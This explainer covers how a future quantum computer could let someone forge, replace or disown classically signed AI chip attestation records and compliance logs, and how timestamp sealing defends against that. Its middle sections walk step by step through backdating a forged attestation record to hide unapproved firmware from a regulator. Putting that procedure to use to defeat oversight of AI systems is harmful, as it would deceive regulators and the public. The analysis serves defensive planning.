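# Retroactive forgery of classically signed AI compliance records

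## What records does AI oversight keep, and what does a signature on them prove?

Retroactive forgery means making a false record that appears to come from the past. The usual defence for computer files is a digital signature, a number attached to a file that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret key for either from public information. No one has publicly shown such a machine, but anyone who had one could backdate a false record to 2027 and sign it, and the signature would pass every check.

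Much of the oversight of AI relies on records, because a regulator cannot go back and observe what hardware a company was running three years ago or what the company did with it. These records come from two sources. A chip can produce an attestation record, which is a statement, signed by the chip, of its identity, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and configuration. The company that operates the chip can keep a compliance log, which is a signed record of its training runs, model versions, tests or use of computing power.

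### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-384, the hash function that most of the chips below use, turns a file of any length into 384 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. Signers therefore sign the hash in place of the whole file.

The signer holds a signing key, which is a secret number, and gives out a public key computed from it. In ECDSA on the standard curve P-384, the signing key is a number *d* of up to 384 bits, and the public key is a point *Q* = *d*·*G* on the curve, where *G* is a starting point fixed by the standard. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in a fraction of a second, but no published method makes it feasible for ordinary computers to calculate *d* from *Q*. The scheme's security depends on that difference.

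To sign a file whose hash is *h*, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, takes *r* from the horizontal coordinate of the point *k*·*G*, and computes

*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k*

with all the arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. A checker who has the file, the public key and the signature computes the point (*h*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q* and accepts if its horizontal coordinate matches *r*. (It does for a genuine signature, because the sum works out to *k*·*G*.)

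The signing calculation uses the file, the signing key and a random number, but not the time. A signature computed in 2036 over a file dated 2027 therefore has the same form as one computed in 2027, and the check accepts both.

A public key is just a number, so the checker needs a way to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement by another party that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. That party has its own certificate, signed by yet another party, and so on up to a self-signed root certificate, which the checker trusts because it got a copy directly. This series is called a certificate chain. Because each certificate relies on a signature, the chain is only as secure as the signature schemes used in it.

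### What a chip signs

NVIDIA is the dominant maker of data-centre AI chips, and its attestation system is the best documented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how it works on the H100, a Hopper-generation graphics processor (GPU), partly by intercepting the reports and certificates as the driver software handled them.

The verifier (whoever wants to check the chip) normally begins the exchange by sending a random number, called a nonce, as a challenge. The chip includes the nonce in what it signs. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* specifies a nonce of 32 random bytes for one family of devices and gives its purpose as preventing replay, in which someone answers a new challenge with an old record.

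NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into each chip at the factory. The chip combines this secret with measurements (hashes of firmware or configuration) of certain firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs its reports. Updating that firmware therefore produces a new attestation key, so one chip may sign with several over its life, all certified by the same identity key.

The H100's chain from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root has five certificates: attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a false chain that matches it.

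Gu and colleagues found that the report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds a hash of one component, along with its size and format. A verifier checks the report's signature and then compares the hashes with a list of expected values, which NVIDIA publishes in separately signed files. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state, even if the signature is valid.

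The H100 study does not specify what each of the 64 records measures. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* does list what a network chip, the NVLink6 switch that connects GPUs to one another, reports about itself. Of its 51 numbered slots, 32 are reserved. The others hold hashes of the firmware and its configuration, version numbers, hashes of the hardware configuration, device identifiers, and the status of any loaded debugging tokens. No field records a date, a time, or anything about the work passing through the switch. A record like this can show that a device was running approved firmware, but not which model somebody was training on the machines around it.

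The signature at the end is classical. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five separate parts that attest in the switch tray of a GB200 system, from the management controller to the boot software. The GB200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. All five parts use SHA-384 for hashing and ECDSA P-384 for signing. Through one of the tray's interfaces, the requester can omit the random challenge, and the tray's own management controller then generates one. This matters for old records because an outsider has no random number of their own to look for in a record made this way.

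Some of the certificates are short-lived. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a six-level chain on the ConnectX-9 network adapter. The top three certificates are stored in the device's software image, and the factory installs the fourth in write-protected memory. The device generates the last two each time it boots and holds them in volatile memory. The lowest certificate's key signs the measurements. An operator who wants a record to be checkable in ten years should save the whole chain with it, because the device may have been scrapped by then.

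People usually see a verifier's summary. Intel (2026) publishes a sample from its attestation service, covering Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA's service has checked. For each GPU, it gives the challenge, a unique device number, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off, and whether the signature and measurements passed. It also gives 31 December 9999 as the expiry date of the device's certificate chain. In the same sample, the certificates behind the lists of expected values expire in 2027. A checker in 2036 who relies on expiry dates to weed out stale evidence will therefore find the certificates for those lists expired but the device's own certificates unexpired.

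NVIDIA has announced that Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is in full production and offers hardware-level attestation for a whole rack. As of early 2026, its network parts still used classical cryptography for attestation. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2023), an NVIDIA manual updated to version 5.0 in March 2026, covers two of these parts, the NVLink6 switch and the ConnectX-9. Both attest through version 1.1 of SPDM, the standard protocol devices use to report their measurements. The manual's protocol page, NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274*, lists only two algorithms, SHA-384 and the P-384 curve. Converge Digest reports that BlueField-4, the platform's data processing unit, also uses SPDM 1.1.

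The standards have moved ahead of these parts and now include post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers. DMTF (2025), the industry body behind SPDM, announced support for post-quantum cryptography in June 2025, and its *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) names two such signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that signs part of the GB200 switch tray's attestation, follows a different standard. *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026) reports that the latest version of that standard adds ML-DSA. These new specifications do not change chips built to earlier ones.

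The Rubin GPU itself is harder to assess because the networking manual does not cover it. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, gave a talk on attesting whole Vera Rubin racks, but their abstract mentions no signature algorithm. NVIDIA has also issued version 6.0 of the manual, which may change the list for the network parts. Some part of Vera Rubin may still be able to make post-quantum signatures. But even if the Rubin GPU can, the records that Hopper and Blackwell systems have already signed remain classically signed.

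### What an operator signs

The compliance log records what people did with the hardware, which an attestation record does not cover. An entry might include when a training run began, which model version it produced, how much computing power it used, which safety tests the model went through and who approved the next step. The operator's own software writes the entry and signs it with a key the operator holds.

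Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes a log of this kind for AI agents. Each entry records an action, who authorised it, the inputs and the outcome, and the entries are chained so that later tampering can be detected. Such chains commonly include each entry's hash in the next entry, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. Sokolov compares the log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself, and a hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder built by somebody other than the airline. If the operator has swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the log can be well formed and correctly signed yet describe something that never happened, because the signature shows which key produced an entry but not what software held the key.

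Sokolov proposes tying the two records together, and tested this in a small experiment with an emulated TPM on one workstation. The TPM's signed statement included a hash of the log entry's outcome and a fresh challenge. An honest statement passed. When Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature still verified, but the checker flagged the mismatch with the expected value. An old statement sent in reply to a new challenge failed, as did a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement.

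These are the right tests, though the result is a demonstration on emulated hardware. The checker was also present in every test, with a challenge it knew to be fresh. Someone who opens the archive ten years later has neither advantage.

### How long the law wants records kept

The retention periods in the two best-known AI laws differ by a factor of twenty. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies most of its record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and sets separate documentation duties for general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers of the largest models to publish safety documents.

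| Law | What someone must keep | For how long | Signature required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | At least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality-management documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market | No |
| AI Act, Article 47 | The declaration that a high-risk system conforms to the Act | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Yes, by hand or electronically |
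| AI Act, Article 54 | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model, kept by a non-EU provider's representative in the EU | 10 years after the model goes on the market | No |
| SB 53 | The full text of passages that a developer blacks out in its published safety documents | Five years | No |

Neither law requires chip attestation. The AI Act requires a signature on the declaration of conformity, a formal statement of about a page, but not on the logs or technical documentation that would support it. A company can meet its logging duty with unsigned text files and delete most of them after six months. Signed archives like those discussed here exist because operators, customers or auditors want them, or because a future rule or treaty might require them.

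The ten-year retention periods matter most. A company that puts a system on the market in 2027 must keep its documentation until 2037, and if it files signed records with that documentation, it is relying on the signatures to remain trustworthy for just as long.

### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved exactly these bytes. As long as the key has stayed secret, this rules out a careless edit, a corrupted file or a rival's fabrication. It does not show that the entry is true or when it was signed. Any date in the entry is just text, and the signer could have typed a false one.

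Chaining the entries fixes their order relative to one another, but it does not solve this problem, because whoever holds the signing key can rebuild the chain from any point and sign it again.

The random challenge helps a little more, but it establishes only the earliest date a record could have been made. Suppose a regulator sent a chip a random number on 12 May 2027 and kept a note of having done so. A record containing that number cannot be older than 12 May 2027, because nobody could have guessed the number beforehand. But someone who forges an old record makes it after the date written on it, so catching them requires evidence that the record already existed by a given day. Neither the challenge nor the signature provides that evidence.

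Only someone who holds the signing key can backdate a record, so the risk of backdating is tolerable as long as keys stay secret. A chip's key is locked in its silicon. A quantum computer that could recover signing keys would let anyone with access to it backdate records too.

As an example, a fictional laboratory runs 20,000 AI chips. From January 2025 until the end of 2029, each chip produces one attestation record an hour, signed with ECDSA P-384, for a total of 480,000 records a day and 876,480,000 over the five years. The laboratory's own monitoring server sends the challenges, collects the answers and files each one with its certificate chain by date and hour of arrival.

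In a hypothetical case, a regulator in 2036 questions one of these records and wants to know whether a particular chip was running the approved firmware at 14:00 on 12 May 2027. The signature verifies, the certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the hashes match the approved list. But the time comes from the filing system and the challenge from the laboratory's own server, so the regulator must rely on the laboratory alone for when the record was made.

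## What can a forger do to an archive once the signing key is recovered?

A large quantum computer can compute the chip's signing key from the public key without touching the chip. The laboratory filed that public key with the record of 12 May 2027, inside the certificate. Once such a computer exists, a regulator who questions the record can no longer assume that the chip signed it just because nobody could get the signing key out of the silicon.

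### From the public key to the signing key

The mathematician Peter Shor published the method in 1994. Roetteler, Naehrig and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum Resource Estimates for Computing Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, set out how it works on the curves that ECDSA uses. The attacker knows the starting point *G* and the public key *Q* = *d*·*G*, and wants *d*. For any pair of numbers (*u*, *v*), the attacker can compute the point

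*u*·*G* + *v*·*Q* = (*u* + *v*·*d*)·*G*

Many pairs give the same point, because raising *v* by 1 and lowering *u* by *d* leaves the point unchanged. The results therefore repeat in a pattern that depends on *d*. An ordinary computer would have to try pairs until it happened to find a repeat. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of all the pairs, computes the point for all of them in one pass, and applies a Fourier transform, an operation that picks out repeating patterns. Measuring the result gives two numbers *a* and *b* such that, after some rounding, *b* = *a*·*d* modulo the number of points on the curve. The attacker then divides to get *d* and can confirm it by checking that *d*·*G* equals *Q*.

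A closely related procedure breaks RSA. An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Shor's algorithm finds how often the powers of a chosen number repeat modulo *N*. From that, a forger can compute the primes and then the signing key.

Longer keys add little protection against a quantum computer. Moving from a 256-bit curve to P-384 raises the work of the best known attack on ordinary computers from about 2^128 steps to about 2^192, a factor of 2^64. The same move multiplies a quantum computer's work by only about 3.5 on the circuits that Roetteler and colleagues designed.

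An archive also gives the attacker plenty of time. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, distinguish attacks that must finish within minutes, while a payment is in transit, from "at-rest" attacks on public keys that have been exposed for years. Slower types of quantum computer could probably manage only at-rest attacks, but an archive forger needs nothing faster. Their main example is some 1.7 million bitcoin behind exposed public keys, much of it abandoned, so that no owner will ever move it to a safer key. Likewise, nobody can go back and give an archived 2027 record a different key.

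Leaving the certificates out of the archive would not hide the public key either. Anyone with a file and its ECDSA signature can solve the verification equation for the public key, *Q*, and narrow it down to a few candidates.

It also doesn't matter to the forger how the key is recovered. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have reported mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, without naming the algorithms, and a shortcut to *d* on an ordinary computer would work just as well.

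### Why the hashes survive

Shor's algorithm needs a repeating pattern, and a good hash function has none. The general quantum tool against hashes is Grover's algorithm, which searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps and helps find a file that matches a given hash. A related algorithm helps find a collision, meaning any two files that share a hash. Tommaso Gagliardoni pointed out the difference in Kobeissi's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025), a thread on a mailing list run by NIST, the US standards agency. For a hash of *n* bits, the collision algorithm takes about 2^(*n*/3) steps.

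| Task | SHA-256 | SHA-384 |
|---|---|---|
| Match a given hash, ordinary computer | 2^256 | 2^384 |
| Match a given hash, quantum computer | 2^128 | 2^192 |
| Find any collision, ordinary computer | 2^128 | 2^192 |
| Find any collision, quantum computer | about 2^85 | 2^128 |

Even the smallest number here is out of reach. At a billion steps a second, 2^85 steps take more than a billion years, and the collision algorithm also needs an enormous table that the machine can consult in superposition. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, add that Grover's algorithm gains little from running on many machines at once. (They list 2^85 as the cost of matching a given SHA-256 hash, which looks like the collision figure under the wrong label.)

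An outsider who wants to alter a true record without changing its hash must match a given hash, which is harder than finding a collision (any two files with the same hash). Collisions are a danger mainly when the operator writes both files, say an innocent log entry and a damaging one, and plans to swap them later. SHA-384 leaves a wide margin against both attacks, so a forger has to write a new record with a new hash and sign it.

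### Inventing a record

Suppose that the laboratory loaded unapproved firmware onto the chip for an hour on 12 May 2027 and switched off monitoring while it ran. The archive has a gap at 14:00. In 2036, with a regulator asking questions, somebody at the laboratory gets access to a quantum computer and fills the gap:

1. The forger opens a genuine record from 11 May, when the chip was running the approved firmware, and reads the attestation public key *Q* from its certificate.
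2. The quantum computer calculates *d* from *Q*.
3. The forger copies the body of the 11 May record, replaces the random challenge with a new one, and adjusts any other field that normally changes from hour to hour. The forger also enters the new challenge in the monitoring server's own list.
4. An ordinary computer signs the new body with *d*, which gives a new signature (*r*, *s*).
5. The forger attaches the genuine certificates from 11 May, files everything under 14:00 on 12 May, and sets the file's date to match.

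Only the second step needs a quantum computer. Without one, the forger could refile the 11 May record unchanged, but the same challenge would then appear twice in the archive. Changing the challenge invalidates the old signature, and before the key was recovered, only the chip could produce a new one.

The forged record passes all of the regulator's checks. The signature fits the public key because the forger used the matching signing key. The certificate chain is genuine and leads to NVIDIA's root. The firmware hashes match the approved list because they came from a chip running approved firmware. The challenge matches the server's list. Closer study of the signature will not expose the forgery, because the forger computes *r* and *s* with the same formula as the chip, using the same *d* and a random *k*.

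*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) defines a formal test of whether an attacker can forge the signed logs that hospitals, drug companies and banks keep of their AI systems. The attacker receives the public key, can request any number of genuine records, and wins by producing a valid record that the system never issued. Kao proves that a log with post-quantum signatures and a sound hash passes the test. A log with classical signatures fails because the attacker can use Shor's algorithm to recover the signing key from the public key, then sign any record they want.

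Someone other than the operator could forge records. Kao assumes an attacker who can copy every record and can delete, reorder or insert records in storage. A rival could forge a record of unapproved firmware and plant it in an honest laboratory's archive or, without access to the storage, publish it as a leak.

### Replacing a true record

If the laboratory had left monitoring on, the archive would hold a true record of the unapproved firmware. The forger would then replace that record with the invented one. Each of the chip's attestation records is independent of the others, so the forger would not need to change any others.

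A chained compliance log takes only a little more work to forge. In the layout that Kao describes, each entry holds eight hashes, which cover the job, the model, the code, the input, the output, the policy in force, the hardware environment and a link to earlier entries. To hide which model a company ran, a forger has to change the model hash, then rebuild and re-sign every later entry so that the links still match.

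Kao's prototype generates about 35,000 signed entries a second on one processor core. A company that runs 1,000 AI jobs a day builds up 3.65 million entries in ten years, which a forger could rewrite at that speed in under two minutes. If the operator signed the whole log with one key, the forger needs the quantum computer only once, to recover the key.

Records kept outside the archive can expose the forgery. If an auditor kept the original entry, or even a later hash from the original chain, it will conflict with the forged version. But no one can tell from the signatures which version is genuine, since both signatures are valid.

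### Disowning a true record

The laboratory can carry out this attack without forging anything or having a quantum computer. Suppose the true record of unapproved firmware is still in the archive and the regulator relies on it. The laboratory replies that quantum computers can now recover signing keys and that one of its enemies must have planted the record.

Signers have always been able to disown a signature by claiming that somebody stole the key. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping*, by Maniatis, Giuli and Baker, describes a signer who does this to escape a burdensome contract. It also describes a victim of a real theft who cannot prove that the thief signed the document.

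Today a laboratory has a weak excuse for disowning a record signed by a chip, because it would have to explain how somebody extracted the key from locked silicon and why they used it on that one record. Once a suitable quantum computer is known to exist, the laboratory can cite it to disown any of the 876,480,000 records in the archive. Inventing a record requires recovering at least one key, but repudiating one requires only a public belief that forgery is possible, so repudiation is probably the attack that regulators would meet most often.

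### Why expiry and revocation do not help

Certificates expire, and an issuer can revoke one early if it learns that a key is no longer secret. Both measures work well for live connections, where the checker knows the current time. For an old record, the checker has to ask whether the certificate was valid on the day of signing, because a signature from 2027 remains valid after its certificate expires in 2030. The checker gets that date from the record, which the forger wrote, or from the filing system, which the forger arranged. If the certificate ran from 2026 to 2030, the forger will choose a date in that period.

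Revocation fails for the same reason. If NVIDIA revoked the chip's certificate from 1 March 2035, a forged record dated 12 May 2027 would still fall in the period when the certificate was valid. NVIDIA could instead revoke it from the beginning and tell verifiers to reject everything the key ever signed. That would stop the forger, but it would also discard every true record from the chip, which would help a laboratory with something to hide.

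Maniatis and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the missing date, without which nobody can tell whether a signature was made before or after the key was compromised. They propose timestamps from an outside service, and note that storing the certificates with the document is not enough because the root certificate also ages.

### One chip's key or the maker's key

The forger in the example recovered an attestation key, which belongs to one chip running one version of its firmware. That was enough because the archive already held a certificate for the approved version. To make it look as if the chip ran firmware it never ran, the forger would instead recover the device identity key and use it to certify a newly generated attestation key. The public half of the identity key is one step up in the same certificate chain.

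| Key recovered | What the forger can make | Recoveries needed to forge for all 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Records of one chip on one firmware version | At least 20,000 |
| Device identity key | Records of one chip on any firmware version | 20,000 |
| Maker's root key | Chips that never existed, and false identities for real ones | 1 |

If a quantum computer needed an hour to recover each key, one machine would take more than two years to recover 20,000 device identity keys, but only an hour to recover the root key.

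A forger who has the root signing key can generate all the lower keys on a laptop and sign a certificate for each, down to the attestation key of a chip that no factory made. These certificates pass a check against the verifier's own copy of the genuine root certificate, because the forger signed them with the matching key. A rival could invent 5,000 chips, write a year of hourly records for each, and present the 43.8 million records as proof that the laboratory ran an undeclared cluster. The rival would not need access to the laboratory's archive, because the root's public key is available to anyone who checks the maker's chips.

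Forging a new identity for a real chip is riskier, because the new certificate would contain a different public key from the one in the chip's genuine records, and a regulator who compared the records would notice. A forger would therefore do best to use the root key only for chips with no earlier records, and to rewrite an existing chip's history with that chip's own key.

Root certificates also typically run for 20 to 30 years, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), so verifiers will still trust many of today's classical roots well after quantum computers threaten them. A maker can switch to a post-quantum root for new chips, but the old records will still depend on the old root.

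### How this differs from harvested encryption

A forger can start on the day a quantum computer is ready, without having collected anything beforehand, because the public keys will still be available. In the better-known quantum threat, "harvest now, decrypt later", a spy records encrypted messages today and decrypts them when the computer arrives, so only messages intercepted at the time are at risk. Nothing can protect a message that a spy has already copied, but an operator can still protect an existing record at any time before its signing key is recovered, for instance with a timestamp.

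Signatures in a compliance archive are kept so that people can check them later, which weakens the case for treating them as the less urgent half of the move to post-quantum cryptography, as engineers often do with signatures. *Post-Quantum Identity-Based TLS for 5G Service-Based Architecture and Cloud-Native Infrastructure* (2026) gives the usual reason, that authentication happens in real time, so an attacker would need a quantum computer during the connection. In the NIST thread, Uri Blumenthal of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described the common view that forging today's session in ten years is pointless. That is true of connections, because nobody looks at a site's signature again once the browser has checked it and the session has ended.

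The name "trust now, forge later" is recent and has more than one claimant. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who sells quantum-security services, writes in *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* that he introduced the idea in 2018 as "Sign Today, Forge Tomorrow". The certificate company Sectigo used the present name in *Root Causes 505*, a podcast episode of 13 June 2025 about files signed with RSA or elliptic curves. A month later Mike Ounsworth of the security company Entrust proposed the same name in the NIST thread, apparently as his own coinage. He applied it to a narrower problem, that of passports, satellites and other devices whose makers fix the trusted root key at manufacture and cannot change it afterwards. In September 2025 Ivezic updated an earlier article on the risk to use the newer name, which he thought sounded better. The archive problem is closer to Sectigo's use of the name.

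### Email as a precedent

Email has already faced a smaller version of this problem. Mail servers sign outgoing messages under a scheme called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) so that the receiving server can check where a message came from and filter out spam. The sender's public key is in the internet's public address directory. The signature serves its purpose within hours, but it stays attached to the message in the recipient's mailbox.

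*Ok Google* (2020), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes how DKIM signatures came to be used as evidence. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and displayed the DKIM result beside each one. ProPublica and the Associated Press later used DKIM to authenticate other leaked mail. In 2020 a researcher used it to check a 2015 email said to come from Hunter Biden's laptop. Google had stopped using the key that signed it years before, but people had saved copies of the public key. A signature meant to last an afternoon was therefore used as evidence five years later, and the same might happen to a chip's attestation.

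Forgery also has a precedent in email. In 2012 Zachary Harris noticed that Google was signing its DKIM mail with 512-bit RSA keys, short enough for ordinary computers to factor. Using rented machines, he recovered the signing key from the public key in hours and forged emails from Google's two founders. Google and other providers moved to longer keys, but a quantum computer could factor those too. *Mapping Quantum Threats* (Benitez, 2025) lists DKIM among the exposed systems for this reason.

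Green thought that lasting proof was a mistake in email, because it rewards people who steal messages. He asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old signing keys, so that anyone could forge an old Gmail message and a stolen one would prove nothing. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, describes signatures that become forgeable automatically after a delay. Some people have adopted Green's simpler proposal, including a developer writing as diziet, who released a tool that automatically changes a mail server's keys and publishes the old ones (*DKIM*, 2023).

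Green proposed that Google deliberately publish its email-signing key so that anyone could forge old emails. A quantum computer that recovered a compliance archive's signing key would make the archive's records forgeable in the same way. Green's critics pointed out that anyone who had timestamped an email before Google published the key could still prove it was genuine. Green agreed, but thought few thieves would bother to timestamp the emails they stole.

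Under Green's plan, Google would publish its old keys, and from that day everyone would know to distrust old signatures. A government or company that could recover signing keys with a quantum computer might tell no one. Green raised a similar worry about Google's old keys, which somebody might already have stolen. As long as the theft stayed secret, the thief could forge mail that everybody else would accept as real.

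## When do classically signed records stop being safe to rely on?

The answer depends on two dates. The break date is the first day someone can recover the relevant signing keys, and that person may keep the break secret. A verifier picks the cut-off date, after which a classical signature alone no longer counts as proof. A regulator has to set the cut-off without knowing the break date.

Suppose someone secretly recovers a P-384 signing key for the first time in 2031, and a university does so publicly in 2034. The regulator then knows that the break came no later than 2034, but not how much earlier. Any record that nobody can show existed before the break is in doubt, whatever date it carries, because a forger working in 2032 could have dated it 2027. The regulator also can't tell how early outside evidence of a record's existence needs to be. A copy that an auditor received in 2028 is probably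 safe, but one received in 2032 might be a forgery.

A cut-off therefore has to apply to the date by which a record can be shown to have existed, not the date written in it. An operator can meet the cut-off by sealing the record in time with a timestamp that a quantum computer cannot forge. The timestamp must cover the record, its signature and the certificates needed to check the signature. With a cut-off of 31 December 2030, a record dated 2027 would count if it was sealed in 2029 but not if it was sealed in 2032, even if the chip really signed it in 2027.

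### How large a quantum computer the attack needs

Quantum computers hold information in qubits, which are error-prone. A long calculation needs error correction, which combines hundreds of physical qubits (the ones in the hardware) into one reliable logical qubit. Estimates of the computing resources an attack needs therefore include the numbers of physical and logical qubits, and often the number of Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the computation.

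In 2026, Babbush and colleagues at Google published a detailed estimate for breaking a 256-bit curve. They designed one circuit with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They calculate that either would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They assume superconducting hardware in which one operation in a thousand fails and each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a flat chip. They note that bolder hardware assumptions could lower the number of physical qubits substantially.

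They withheld the circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof that lets others confirm the qubit and gate counts. The estimate no longer depends on that proof alone. Żarski and colleagues report that in June 2026 an independent group published a construction with comparable costs for the main subroutine, which adds two points on the curve. An open competition to improve that subroutine followed. By late July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was more than 50% below the reference circuit's, although their costs are counted differently.

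The chips described earlier sign with P-384, so the Google figures need scaling up. The number of logical qubits grows roughly in proportion to the key length, so a key 1.5 times as long (384 bits rather than 256) needs about 1,800. The number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the length, or about 3.4 times, which takes it from 90 million to about 300 million. Half a million physical qubits becomes 750,000, plus a margin because a longer calculation needs stronger error correction. These estimates are rough because Google designed its circuits for Bitcoin's curve, where the arithmetic may take less computation.

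| Target | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, 2019 estimate | about 6,190 | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048, 2025 estimate | 1,399 | 897,864 | under a week |
| RSA-3072, 2025 estimate | 2,043 | not estimated | not estimated |
| 256-bit curve, Google's 2026 estimate | 1,200 | under 500,000 | minutes |
| P-384, scaled from the row above | about 1,800 | probably under 1 million | tens of minutes |

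The RSA figures are from the survey by Żarski and colleagues, which covers work up to 30 September 2026 and still uses Craig Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048. Gidney makes the same hardware assumptions as Google and also assumes a one-microsecond error-correction cycle. On these numbers, breaking P-384 would take a machine about the same size as breaking RSA-2048 would.

Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to the same survey. If the largest has 3,000, it would need about 170 times as many to attack a 256-bit curve with Google's design, and perhaps 300 times as many for P-384. The qubits would also need to be good enough for error correction to work across the whole machine, which is probably harder than adding qubits.

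The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 also fell by a factor of 22 between 2019 and 2025, a drop that didn't depend on building a larger quantum computer. Żarski and colleagues expect that newer error-correcting codes could cut the number substantially again, though nobody has yet made those codes work on a large processor.

*Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) turns estimates of this kind into dates. Its scenarios put the break of a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033, depending on error rates and machine design. The early end looks hard to reach on Google's figures, since machines would have to grow more than a hundredfold within about a year. The early 2030s are more plausible, and P-384 might be broken soon afterwards because that needs a machine less than twice as large.

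Their main contribution is a series of practice problems on curves from 6 to 256 bits, meant to let the public follow progress. When they wrote, nobody had run the full attack even on a small curve of this type. They concede that the series may not give reliable warning, because teams choose what to publish and progress can be sudden. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing details of improved attacks. If others follow that advice, the public will have less warning of a break, and a regulator should assume that somebody may already have a more efficient attack than any published.

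### A rule for archives

Whether a particular record survives depends on three lengths of time, all counted from today:

- *x* is the number of years for which someone may need the record as evidence.
- *y* is the number of years until the operator seals it.
- *z* is the number of years until the break.

If *x* is less than *z*, nobody needs the record by the time forgery becomes possible. If *y* is less than *z*, the operator has sealed the record in time, and a later forger cannot produce a seal with an earlier date. The record is lost only if both fail, that is, if

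*x* > *z* and *y* > *z*

The better-known rule for secrets comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. There *x* is the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* is the number of years until its sender switches to post-quantum encryption, and *z* is again the time until the break. The sender is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Mosca adds the two periods because the sender keeps using the old encryption until year *y*, and the last message sent that way must stay secret for another *x* years. The sender cannot take back a copy that a spy has already made, but sealing a signed record protects it equally well whether it is done on the day the record is made or on the last day before the break.

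| *x* | *y* | *z* | The record | A secret with the same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | Safe, because the operator seals it in time | Exposed, since 12 > 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | Lost | Exposed, since 16 > 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Safe, because nobody needs it after year 3 | Exposed, since 9 > 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Safe | Safe, since 4 < 5 |

The third row is less reassuring for an operator that is still producing records. A record made in year 4 and needed for three years must stay reliable until year 7. If the break comes in year 5 and sealing waits until year 6, the record will not be safe to rely on for its last two years. A growing archive always contains recent records that will be needed after the break, so the operator has to keep *y* smaller than *z*, however short the retention period.

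The operator controls *y* but can only guess at *z*. A regulator who later judges the archive doesn't know the true break date either, so they use the cut-off date in place of *z*. An operator who seals a record after the cut-off but before the real break has protected the record but cannot prove it.

### The official dates

Governments have set several deadlines for moving to post-quantum signatures. These deadlines govern which signatures a system may use, but none sets a date after which an old signature stops counting as evidence.

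Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption keys by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). The order excludes National Security Systems, which handle classified and military information. It also calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would require "covered contractors" to meet the federal cryptography standards by the end of 2030. The law firm Wiley points out in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) that the order does not define that term. An AI laboratory might therefore face a deadline under this order, but only if it sells to the government.

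National Security Systems follow a separate list of approved algorithms called CNSA 2.0, from the National Security Agency (NSA). Under the default timetable in Stern's (2026) slides for the agency, new purchases must be quantum-resistant from 2027, all equipment must support quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030, and all systems must use them by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the first date as 1 January 2027. The NSA allows some exceptions, and a classified AI cluster built around network parts that attest only with P-384 would presumably need one.

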